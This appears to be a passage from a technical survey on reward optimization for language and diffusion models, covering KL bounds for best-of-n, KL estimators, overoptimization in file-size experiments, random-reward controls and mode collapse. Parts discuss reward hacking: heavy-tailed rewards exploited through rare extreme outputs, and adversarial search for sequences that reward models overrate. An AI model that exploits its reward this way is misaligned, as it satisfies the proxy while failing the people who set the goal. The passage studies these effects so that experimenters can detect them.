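In this idealized case, best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the possible saving. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n also lay on or near the frontier throughout when they used learned rewards, on a summarization task and a safety task for language models. GRPO, PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) and DPO (which trains directly on preference pairs) fell well short at every KL tested, even though the comparison used the best run from a large search over settings. However, reaching the far end of the frontier with best-of-n took almost 10,000 draws per prompt.

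The formula assumes that no two draws tie. This rarely matters for file sizes in bytes, but word counts often tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, which is equivalent to a format check that half of all outputs pass. Best-of-n can at most guarantee a passing output, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n=16$ and keeps growing with $n$. If 95% of outputs already pass, the true KL can't exceed about 0.05 nats, however large $n$ is.

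Integer lengths are a milder case. Let $p_s$ be the share of the reference model's outputs with score $s$, $F_s$ the share with score $s$ or lower, and $F_s^-$ the share with a strictly lower score. If the program breaks ties at random, best-of-n returns score $s$ with probability $q_s=F_s^n-(F_s^-)^n$, and the exact KL is

$$\sum_s q_s\log\frac{q_s}{p_s}.$$

Suppose a model's answers have ten equally likely word counts and best-of-$n$ sampling picks the shortest. For $n=16$, the exact KL is 1.73 nats, slightly below the 1.84 given by the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n=1{,}000$, the exact KL is just under $\log 10$, or 2.30, while the formula gives 5.91. An experimenter with a word-count objective can estimate the share of answers at each word count from a few thousand reference outputs, then calculate the KL by summing over word counts instead of using the formula.

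The formula also fails when a model often gives the same answer. Beirami and colleagues sampled answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which have few likely replies, and found that the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. A reward for short answers gave similar results. As a rule of thumb, the formula is accurate when $n$ times the probability of the chosen output is far below 1. Published comparisons that rely on the formula overstate how far best-of-n moves from the original model, making the method look less efficient than it is.

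### Bounded and heavy-tailed scores

The formula $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ is based on a normal distribution, which has no lower limit, but a JPEG file can't shrink below a few kilobytes. In the worked example, the formula gives a reduction of 100 kB at about 22 nats, which would mean empty files, so the real gains have to flatten out before that.

A format check shows the flattening most clearly. If the reference model passes with probability $w$, the pass rate can rise by at most $1-w$, and discarding every failure achieves this at a KL of $\log(1/w)$. Any further KL comes from moving probability among outputs that already pass. If a run's KL keeps climbing while its score stays flat, the model is changing in ways that the objective doesn't reward.

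Heavy tails cause the opposite problem, because the average score can rise a lot with almost no KL. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a score heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that some model then has an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model makes an extremely high-scoring output slightly more likely.

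For instance, suppose the objective is to write long texts, and one time in a million the reference model gets stuck in a loop and writes a million characters. Making the loop happen one time in a thousand adds about 1,000 characters to the average length, with a KL of only 0.006 nats. If the other texts vary by a few hundred characters, the overall standard deviation is a little over 1,000 characters, and the Gaussian formula gives a maximum gain of only about 110. The median barely changes because 999 texts in 1,000 are about as long as before, so recording it alongside the mean would show that the gain comes from rare, extremely long texts.

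Strictly speaking, a score with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed. But with a very high cap on text length, a score can still behave as if it were, and a lower cap prevents this. File-size reduction doesn't have this problem because, if a typical picture is 100 kB, no picture can be hundreds of kilobytes smaller.

Learned rewards have no obvious maximum, so Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models had heavy-tailed scores. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was not an efficient way to increase reward. Both models were of modest size, and the researchers warn that future ones may have heavier tails.

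An experimenter doesn't have to assume any particular shape. With $N$ scored outputs from the reference model for one prompt, the tilted distribution gives output $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}},$$

and the estimates are $\sum_i w_i r_i$ for the average score and $\sum_i w_i\log(Nw_i)$ for the KL. Repeating this for several values of $\beta$ traces the whole frontier before any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* did this with 8,192 responses per prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 were usually enough, though small values of $\beta$ needed more. The method can't see past its own sample. With 1,000 pictures the estimated KL can never exceed $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, and an extreme output that the reference model produces once in a million draws will almost certainly be missing.

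### Estimating KL for a language model

A language model gives the probability of each token it writes, so software can compare the trained and reference models on the same text. The number of possible texts is far too large to add up the KL exactly, and experimenters estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine the two most common estimators. For each token, let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's. The estimators are

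$$\text{K1}=-\log\rho,\qquad \text{K3}=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

The experimenter draws texts from the trained model, adds up the estimator's values over the tokens in each text, and averages these sums over texts. Both estimators equal the true KL on average. Suppose the trained model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the reference model's probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14 nats, the true KL, but K3 varies much less and is never negative.

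With a length objective, the total KL for each text can change while the average per token stays the same. For example, an answer of 400 tokens at 0.005 nats per token has a total KL of 2 nats. If training cuts answers to 100 tokens and the per-token figure stays the same, the total falls to 0.5 nats, but a plot of per-token KL shows no change. The formulas for tilting and best-of-n use the total, so it matters which figure the log records.

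An estimator that measures KL correctly can still make a poor penalty. Training software can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. When the software differentiates the loss, it ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which texts the model writes. With K1 in the loss, the remaining part of the gradient averages to zero, so there is no penalty on average, only noise. Shah and colleagues trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with all four combinations:

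| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient correct on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | yes | stable |
| K1 | loss | no | unstable |
| K3 | reward | no | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | no | stable |

GRPO normally uses the K3 estimator of KL in the loss. Two papers can therefore report the same penalty weight, such as 0.1, for different penalties. This is another reason to measure the KL separately after training.

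### Estimating KL for a diffusion model

Software can't do the same for finished pictures, because it would have to add up every sequence of denoising steps that leads to each one. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, use the steps instead. At each step the bell curve for the next picture has the same width $\sigma_t$ in both models, so the KL for that step depends only on the distance between the two centers, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Adding up the steps gives

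$$D_{\text{path}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where the average is over pictures in progress from the trained model. This is the KL between whole denoising paths, and it is at least as large as the KL between the finished pictures. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) explains why. Discarding information, here everything except the last picture, can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The same principle makes the best-of-n formula an upper bound when scores tie, since a coarse score discards part of the ranking.

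The gap has a definite size:

$$D_{\text{path}}=D_{\text{image}}+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p}\big[D(\text{path given }x_0)\big].$$

The last term compares how the two models arrive at the same picture. It is zero if training changes only how often each picture appears, not how the model produces it. A trained model could instead produce the same distribution of pictures as the reference model but sketch the background before the dog rather than after it. Its path KL could then be large even though its image KL would be zero.

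The path KL can also be on a different scale from the best-of-n figures. Stable Diffusion v1.4 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If training shifts each number by 1% of the step's noise at each of 50 steps, the path KL is $16{,}384\times50\times0.01^2/2$, or about 41 nats. Best-of-n would need more than $10^{18}$ draws to reach that figure by its formula, but this doesn't mean the training run was that selective.

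Many newer methods don't even compute the path KL. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the usual penalty is the squared difference between the directions in which the two networks move the picture. With the right weight for each step, this equals the path KL, but some of the fastest methods choose the weights by rule of thumb and evaluate the difference on finished pictures with fresh noise added. The resulting penalty is a reasonable way to restrain training, but it is neither a KL in nats nor a bound on one.

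### Fair comparisons between methods

Comparing checkpoints from one run, or two runs of the same method, at equal KL is fair. It can also be fair across methods for language models, where the experimenter can estimate the KL between complete texts for every method. The comparison is unfair when a trained image generator is measured by path KL and best-of-n by the KL between finished images. The path KL may be far higher than the trained generator's KL between finished images, which would make training look inefficient.

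Even with good KL estimates, researchers disagree about what comparing methods at equal KL shows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different algorithms optimize. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar gap and interpreted it as a shortcoming of the training methods. These interpretations are compatible because equal KL shows which method gets more reward for a given amount of movement, but movement that doesn't increase reward doesn't mean a method has optimized the objective harder. Some of this extra movement may come from changing the output distribution more on some prompts than others. In the file-size example, moving the distribution by 2 nats on every prompt saves up to 30 kB on average, while moving it by 4 nats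 on half the prompts and not at all on the rest saves at most 21 kB at the same average KL.

Comparing methods at equal reward is the better way to tell which does more damage. The experimenter can plot each off-target measure against file size and compare the curves at, say, 70 kB. Passaro and colleagues compared methods at matched reward and found that theirs, which also rewards closeness to the original range of pictures, produced up to 29% more diversity than training with the usual penalty. The comparison should include the spread of scores, because an average of 70 kB could come from pictures that are all near 70 kB or from a mixture of blank squares and ordinary photographs.

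Comparing methods at equal queries is right for questions about resource use, and it can reverse the ranking found at equal KL. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until an output passes a threshold. In the file-size example, if one picture in 16 passes the threshold, the rule uses 16 queries per picture on average, the same as best-of-16. It saves 29.5 kB per picture, compared with 26.5 kB for best-of-16, but its KL is $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 nats. With a looser threshold that lowers its KL to 1.84 nats, the rule saves only about 22.8 kB, although it also uses only about six queries.

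For a trained model, the count depends on how many pictures people will make with it. A training run of 100 rounds with 256 pictures each uses 25,600 queries once, and each picture made afterwards takes one draw. Best-of-16 takes 15 extra draws for every picture, so training has the lower total after about 1,700 pictures, provided that it reaches the same file size. This count leaves out the computation for updating the network, and including it would raise the number of pictures needed.

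## Optimizing one objective and recording what gets worse

Most experiments with a single programmatic objective follow the file-size runs of Black and colleagues. Their training method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats making a picture as a series of decisions, as reinforcement learning treats a game of chess.

### How DDPO works

At each of the 50 denoising steps, the network takes the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the unfinished picture $x_t$, and produces a slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. It receives a reward only at the last step. After each round of 256 pictures, DDPO rescales the scores separately for each animal, splits the pictures into four batches of 64 and updates the network once per batch.

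The rescaled score is

$$A=\frac{r-m_c}{s_c},$$

where $m_c$ and $s_c$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores for prompt $c$. If dogs average 90 kB with a standard deviation of 10 kB, a 70 kB dog gets $A=2$. If zebras average 135 kB with a standard deviation of 15 kB, a 120 kB zebra gets $A=1$, even though its file is much larger than the average dog's. The averages have to run over several rounds because 256 pictures spread over 398 animals leave most animals with one picture or none. Dividing by $s_c$ also keeps up the pressure. Once dog pictures differ by only 1 kB and the running figures have caught up, saving 1 kB counts for as much as saving 10 kB did at the start.

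After the first batch, the network is no longer the one that drew the pictures. DDPO corrects for this with the ratio of the new probability of each step to the old one,

$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}.$$

The correction becomes inaccurate if the two networks drift apart, so DDPO borrows a rule from PPO called clipping. Each step contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

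to the quantity that training maximizes, where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between the two limits. For a good picture, the contribution stops growing once $\rho_t$ passes $1+\epsilon$, so that step no longer pushes on the network. PPO commonly sets $\epsilon$ to about 0.2, but Black and colleagues found that they needed 0.0001.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, a simpler method that retrains the model on its own pictures and gives the better ones more weight. One version weights each picture by the exponential of its score, as exponential tilting does. Another keeps only the best 10% for each prompt. The retraining loss is a bound on the log-probability of a picture, so exponential weighting only approximates tilting.

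At equal numbers of reward queries, DDPO did better than reward-weighted regression on small files, large files and a learned aesthetic score. Part of the advantage could come from fresher data, since with 50,000 queries DDPO runs about 195 rounds, while reward-weighted regression runs only five rounds of 10,000 pictures each. Black and colleagues checked this by giving reward-weighted regression shorter rounds, which helped up to a point, but it never matched DDPO.

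### What happened to the pictures

Black and colleagues' small-file run produced smooth animals on empty backgrounds. They also ran the opposite experiment, rewarding large files, and the model added sharp edges and fine, noisy texture, which JPEG compresses badly. With further training, it produced only noise.

Clark and colleagues also reversed their score, which measures the error that JPEG compression introduces. Training for high error covered the pictures in busy texture. When they pushed this training too far, the pictures lost much of their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Extra arms presumably add edges, which raise the error.

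Neither paper measured these losses. Black and colleagues plotted file size, showed sample pictures, and wrote that they had chosen not to study overoptimization. In their one numerical check, they trained on a different reward, the learned preference score ImageReward, and also tracked the aesthetic score. Within 25,000 queries, the aesthetic score had started to fall for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", a decline that an average over all the prompts could have hidden.

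In 2026, researchers mostly use file size to show that a new method can raise a score that has no usable gradient. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) plots how quickly several training methods raise a score that rewards small files and one that rewards large files. It also reports 12 other measures at a matched score, but only for runs that optimize the aesthetic predictor. Takakura and colleagues steer a model without training it, using file size and an even simpler score called blueness, the average over pixels of $B-R-G$. On the image model FLUX, they steer for these two scores during the first 10 of 50 steps, because both depend on the picture's broad layout, which forms early. They steer for learned preference scores during the last 40 steps.

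### Does this count as overoptimization?

The large-file run did produce larger files, and only qualities that nobody rewarded got worse, so it is hard to say what went wrong.

Black and colleagues describe overoptimization as reaching a high reward while moving too far from the original model's pictures to be useful. The large-file run fits this description, since a picture of static doesn't show the dog that the prompt requested. The published small-file pictures don't clearly fit it, because a smooth dog on a plain background would suit a website that has to load quickly, and the prompt "dog" doesn't specify a background.

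This definition is weak because it leaves usefulness to taste. Distance from the reference model doesn't determine usefulness either. An octopus with nine arms may be a small departure from that model and still be wrong. A model that draws every dog on a beach has moved a long way but may still be useful.

The narrower definition of overoptimization in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* requires the proxy to rise while the true reward falls. If file size is both the proxy and the true reward, this can't happen, so even a model that produces pure static isn't overoptimized. The file-size runs can meet the definition only if the experimenter chooses a different true reward, such as a score that counts file size only when the picture shows the right animal. The large-file run would then qualify, because its files kept growing after the animals had disappeared from the pictures.

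Whether a file-size run counts as overoptimization depends on what the experimenter values, so the experimenter has to write those values down before training. Otherwise, they could later describe almost any change as either damage or a harmless change of style.

Some loss is also to be expected. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* argues that when high-scoring pictures are far from the training data, raising the reward necessarily makes the pictures less like that data. This is true, but it doesn't explain why one method does more damage than another at the same score. An experimenter can estimate the expected loss by reweighting pictures from the reference model, as in the last section. Suppose 95% of the reference model's pictures show the right animal, and 93% do after reweighting to an average of 80 kB. If a trained model also averages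 80 kB but only 70% of its pictures show the right animal, about 2 points of the 25-point drop go with smaller files and the other 23 come from the training. Reweighting is a fair standard because it selects only on file size, though it isn't the least damaging way possible to reach 80 kB.

### Choosing the off-target measures

For images, the obvious off-target measures are how well the image matches the prompt, image quality, and likelihood under the reference model. The experimenter should choose these measures before training and decide how large a drop in each will count as damage. With 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

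All of these measures normally rely on neural networks, and each can go wrong in a file-size experiment.

*Match to the prompt.* The 398 animals are categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so an ordinary image classifier can check whether an image shows the right animal. But such classifiers can depend heavily on texture. Clark and colleagues trained an image model to make one classify its images as cats, whatever the prompt. Given the prompt "mouse", the model drew an animal that kept most of its mouse shape but had cat-like texture. Training for small files removes texture, so a classifier could fail to identify a smooth dog that any person would recognize.

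Prompts that contain only an animal's name are also as easy to match as GenEval's short prompts, so a few test prompts should ask for what the reward discourages, such as "a dog in a crowded market". For example, Clark and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences kept producing detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

*Image quality.* *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* used five methods to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for low JPEG error and compared the results at roughly equal error. In the table below, FID is the distance between the set of pictures from the trained model and the set from the original. The diversity score is the average difference between pictures for the same prompt, as judged by a neural network.

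| Method | JPEG error | FID | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERF (the paper's own) | 40.2 | 65 | 1.02 | 0.101 |
| RSM | 41.4 | 66 | 0.98 | 0.105 |
| VGG-Flow | 43.0 | 66 | 0.93 | 0.116 |
| DRaFT-LV (Clark and colleagues) | 41.3 | 96 | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| Adjoint Matching | 36.4 | 144 | −0.07 | 0.194 |

RSM and DRaFT-LV are the fairest pair to compare because their JPEG errors are almost identical. DRaFT-LV moved much further from the original pictures than RSM and lost far more preference score, which means that much of its damage wasn't necessary to reach that error. Adjoint Matching looks worst, but it also reached a lower error, which may explain part of the difference.

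The diversity column ranks the five methods in the reverse order of ImageReward, so an experimenter who recorded only diversity would have picked the most damaged model as the best. A diversity score can be high because the model draws many kinds of dog or because each picture is flawed in a different way.

Checking one preference score with another has a different weakness. Clark and colleagues trained on one preference model, HPSv2, and checked the results with another, PickScore. Both were fine-tuned from the same network, OpenCLIP-H, on different human choices. If HPSv2 overrates a picture because of a flaw inherited from that network, PickScore could overrate it too.

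*Likelihood under the reference model.* A damaged picture can still have a high likelihood under the reference model. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models assign the highest likelihood to blurry or cartoon-like pictures, even when the training data contained no cartoons, and that likelihood was higher for pictures with smaller compressed files. Training for small files can therefore raise the likelihood of the pictures while it strips out their detail, and training for large files should lower their likelihood. It is better to test whether the likelihoods stay within the range of ordinary samples from the reference model, because unusually high values are a departure as well as unusually low ones.

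Every measure misses something, so an experimenter should also look at a fixed number of randomly chosen pictures from each checkpoint. People who don't know which run a picture came from can record whether they can name the animal in it.

### Repeating over seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, so two runs with different seeds see different noise and may end with different results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic problems 16 times, using random rewards unrelated to whether the answers were right. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but one run ended at 80%, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Anyone who had run only that one seed would have concluded that random rewards greatly improve accuracy.

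Results should vary less with a real objective than with a random one, though the spread also depends on the training method. When *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* trained on HPSv2 with three seeds per method, the standard deviation of FID was 1.1 for SERF and 18.8 for Adjoint Matching. The paper doesn't give a spread for its JPEG comparison, so the gap between FIDs of 65 and 66 in the table above means little. The gap between 66 and 96 is probably real.

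Repeating a run also takes little compute now. In the same paper, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about three GPU-hours per run. At that rate, five seeds each for small files, large files and random rewards would take about 45 GPU-hours. That rate is for smooth scores, though, and training on the real byte count would probably take longer.

### Running the objective and its opposite

Training for small files and training for large files differ only in the sign of the score, and use the same model, prompts and algorithm. If a quality falls in the small-file runs and rises in the large-file runs, it probably depends on file size. If it falls in both, the cause is more likely strong optimization or the training method.

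*Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* tested both directions on a model that generates 256-by-256-pixel pictures in a single step, and compared its own method with DPO. Here FID measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones.

| Run | Average file | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0 kB | 4.67 | 3.4 |
| Small files, paper's method | 19.2 kB | 4.55 | 38.9 |
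| Large files, paper's method | 46.7 kB | 4.92 | 27.6 |
| Small files, DPO | 18.0 kB | 4.32 | 45.2 |
| Large files, DPO | 37.9 kB | 4.25 | 32.9 |

With the paper's method, the aesthetic score fell by 0.12 for small files and rose by 0.25 for large ones. Together, these results suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to pictures with more texture. Part of the reason may be that, as Black and colleagues mention, the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks. Taken alone, the large-file run would look like an improvement in quality, even though its pictures moved a long way from real ones. With DPO, the score fell by nearly the same amount in both directions (0.35 and 0.42), so most of that loss seems to come from the method and not from file size.

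The two directions should change file size by similar amounts, but DPO shrank the average file by 13 kB and enlarged it by only 7 kB. Comparing the directions can also mislead if both extremes cause the same damage for different reasons. If the prompt asks for a dog, neither a blank picture nor a picture of static will match it, so a fall in prompt match at both extremes wouldn't show that the training method was faulty.

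### Adding a random reward

A random-reward run keeps everything about the training except the information in the score. The simplest way to set one up is to compute the rescaled scores as usual and then shuffle them among the 256 pictures in the round. The scores keep the same spread but are no longer related to the pictures they are attached to.

In theory, such a reward shouldn't push the model in any direction. If $r$ is independent of the picture $x$, the average update is

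$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=0,$$

because probabilities always add up to 1 and the slope of a constant is zero. Any systematic change must then come from something else in the training, such as clipping, or from random drift.

The changes can be large in language models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward control, a researcher would have credited all 29.1 points to the correct feedback. Other model families improved little or got worse.

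Researchers disagree about the cause. Some propose that clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies, and others that the model had seen the benchmark during its original training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, since two versions of one model gained different amounts from identical answers and identical random rewards. The prompts also mattered. When they replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. A random-reward control should therefore use the same starting model and prompts as the main run.

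Image models may react differently, but their training can also cause damage unrelated to the reward. Stable Diffusion makes pictures using guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it in fixed proportions. Black and colleagues first trained only the prediction with the prompt, and performance deteriorated quickly after the first round. They think the proportions no longer suited the changed network, which led to worse pictures and then to worse training. Training the combined prediction solved the problem. A random-reward run would probably have revealed the fault, because the pictures would have deteriorated even without any pressure on file size.

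Together, the three kinds of run narrow down the cause of a loss:

| Prompt match falls in | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| small-file runs only | the reward for small files |
| small-file and large-file runs | strong pressure on file size in either direction |
| all runs, including random | the training procedure |

### Plotting against KL and choosing checkpoints

The random-reward run isn't comparable with the others after the same number of updates, because random updates largely cancel out. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance that the network's parameters have moved. If each update moved the parameters one unit, 100 updates in the same direction would move them 100 units, while 100 in random directions would move them about 10, so the KL would be about 100 times smaller in the random run. If that run's pictures look undamaged, the reason may be that the model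 has barely changed.

Plotting each off-target measure against KL solves this problem, as long as the random run continues until its KL overlaps with that of the others. For a diffusion model, the path KL works here because all the runs use the same method. If prompt match falls at the same rate with KL in every run, the distance moved explains the damage. If it falls faster in the small-file run, the reward is causing damage beyond what movement alone causes.

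Reporting results at several reward strengths is also more informative than reporting just one. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* varied the strength of a reward for large files on 32×32-pixel images. As the average file size rose from 1.29 to 1.42 kB, FID rose from 3.9 to 9.3, and at 1.62 kB it reached 57. Reporting only the 1.42 kB model would make the reward look almost harmless.

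Black and colleagues picked the last good version of each model by eye, as they openly state. That is a sensible way to show what a method can do, but it hides the damage, and different people might stop at different points. A rule fixed in advance avoids this. For its preference rewards, *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* set a target score, tested the model every 20 updates and took the checkpoint closest to the target. A file-size experiment could do the same with targets of 90, 80 and 70 kB.

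Clark and colleagues got intermediate models from one finished run. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged, so multiplying the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the trained one. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, scaling the added weights down preserved more of the PickScore than stopping early or adding a KL penalty did. But training didn't pass through these scaled models, so testing them can't show when PickScore began to fall.

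## Testing for mode collapse

A model can lose variety in training for three reasons. The optimum of the objective may contain only a few kinds of output, so even a perfect training method would drop the rest. Several kinds may score equally well, so nothing stops training from drifting toward one of them. Or the optimum may be varied, but the training method may fail to reach it. A better training method may fix the third problem without a new objective, but it can't fix the first.

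Programmatic objectives make these causes easier to separate because they can give two equally good answers exactly the same score. A learned reward nearly always scores such answers slightly differently, and a small difference can be enough to eliminate one of them. An experimenter can also reweight scored outputs from the reference model to approximate the tilted distribution (the optimum under a KL penalty) and see how much variety it has.

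### Two kinds of passing answer

Suppose a program gives an answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reference model writes passing answers of kind A with probability 0.09 and of kind B with probability 0.01, and its other answers fail. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs under the tilted distribution $p^*$. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

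$$\log\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

If A and B both score 1, the last term is zero and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every penalty weight $\beta$. A weaker penalty moves probability from failing answers to passing ones, but B always gets a tenth of the passing answers' total probability.

Suppose B scores 0.9 and the inverse temperature $1/\beta$ is 50. The last term is then 5, and $e^5$ is about 148, so the ratio becomes about 1,300 to 1. If B scored 0.044 more than A, the two would be equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case with $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting. With that value, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than $10^{43}$.

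Pictures rarely have identical file sizes, and tilting can favor one kind of picture over another even when their average sizes are equal. Suppose pictures of two dog breeds both average 90 kB, with standard deviations of 15 kB and 10 kB, and $\beta$ is 7.5 kB. If each breed's file sizes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, tilting multiplies the breed's total weight by an extra $e^{s^2/(2\beta^2)}$, which is 7.4 for the more variable breed and 2.4 for the other. This triples the more variable breed's frequency relative to the other's, because more of its pictures are very small.

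### Full support and useful variety

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions, while a process reward model, which checks reasoning step by step, learns to catch them. They prove that under a KL penalty the optimal generator gives a nonzero probability to everything the starting model could write, and conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who conclude that common settings of the same objective cause mode collapse.

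Both papers start from the tilted distribution, and both calculations are correct. Juneja and colleagues prove full support, meaning that no output's probability falls to exactly zero. The 1,300 to 1 mixture has full support, but a user who collected 100 passing answers would have only a 7% chance of seeing kind B. Full support is also useless as a test for collapse, because language models compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so even a completely collapsed model has full support, with or without a penalty.

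The proof guarantees little at the settings Juneja and colleagues used. They set the KL penalty to 0.01 and added a bonus of the same weight for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In their formula, the two terms together concentrate the optimum about as much as a $\beta$ of 0.02. The generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that fools the reward model and 0 for one that doesn't. If two wrong steps were equally likely at the start, one that always fools the reward model ends up $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times as likely as one that never does. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates on the best-scoring outputs as the penalty shrinks.

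GX-Chen and colleagues use a demanding standard that counts a distribution as varied only if all high-scoring outputs have a high probability. The 9 to 1 mixture doesn't meet it, which they consider a fault of the objective. But if mode collapse means losing kinds of output that the reference model could produce, the mixture hasn't collapsed, because B was a tenth of the passing answers before training and still is.

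Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) counters mode collapse by raising the score of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. In the example, B would get a bonus of $\beta\log 9$, or 0.044, which makes the optimum an even split. This works well for short answers, but for pictures it would make individual pictures equally likely, so a breed with more possible pictures would still be more common.

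### How tied outputs drift apart

Without a KL penalty, every mixture of A and B has the same average score, and the training dynamics decide which one the model ends up with. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out those dynamics for a model that simply picks one outcome from a list. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its score minus the current average, then ordinary gradient ascent gives

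$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The probabilities appear on the right because the model learns from its own samples, so more common outcomes get more updates. In the example, the average score starts at 0.1 and both passing kinds have an advantage of 0.9. The log ratio of A to B therefore initially grows at a rate of $0.081-0.009=0.072$, although their scores are equal. If we treat all failing answers as one outcome, solving the equations gives an A-to-B ratio of 73 to 1 when 90% of answers pass and about 240 to 1 when 99% pass. The drift slows as failures disappear, because the advantages approach zero.

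Sinha and colleagues' theorem applies only when the objective is the average score alone, so it doesn't support their claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularization or algorithm. Adding a KL penalty makes 9 to 1 the only optimal ratio and pulls the model back toward it. The update rule matters too. The natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, changes each outcome's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, so tied outcomes would stay at 9 to 1. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had already suspected that the update rule contributes to collapse. They proposed a version that moves the model a fixed amount for a given reward, but their results outside the simplest setting were mixed.

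Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, divides each score by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the advantage of being common. Training then converges to probabilities proportional to the scores. With scores of 1 and 0.9, A and B would get 53% and 47%, compared with 1,300 to 1 under tilting. The drawback is that many mediocre outcomes can together take most of the probability. If two outcomes score 1 each and a hundred score 0.1 each, the hundred get 83%.

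In GRPO, the method estimates probabilities from the group of outputs for one prompt. If 14 of 16 answers are of kind A and two are of kind B, each A scores $1/0.875=1.14$ and each B scores $1/0.125=8$. Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers a program can list in full, by training the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 with a score of 1 for any valid answer. They measured the share of valid answers that turned up in repeated sampling, averaged over five seeds:

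| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
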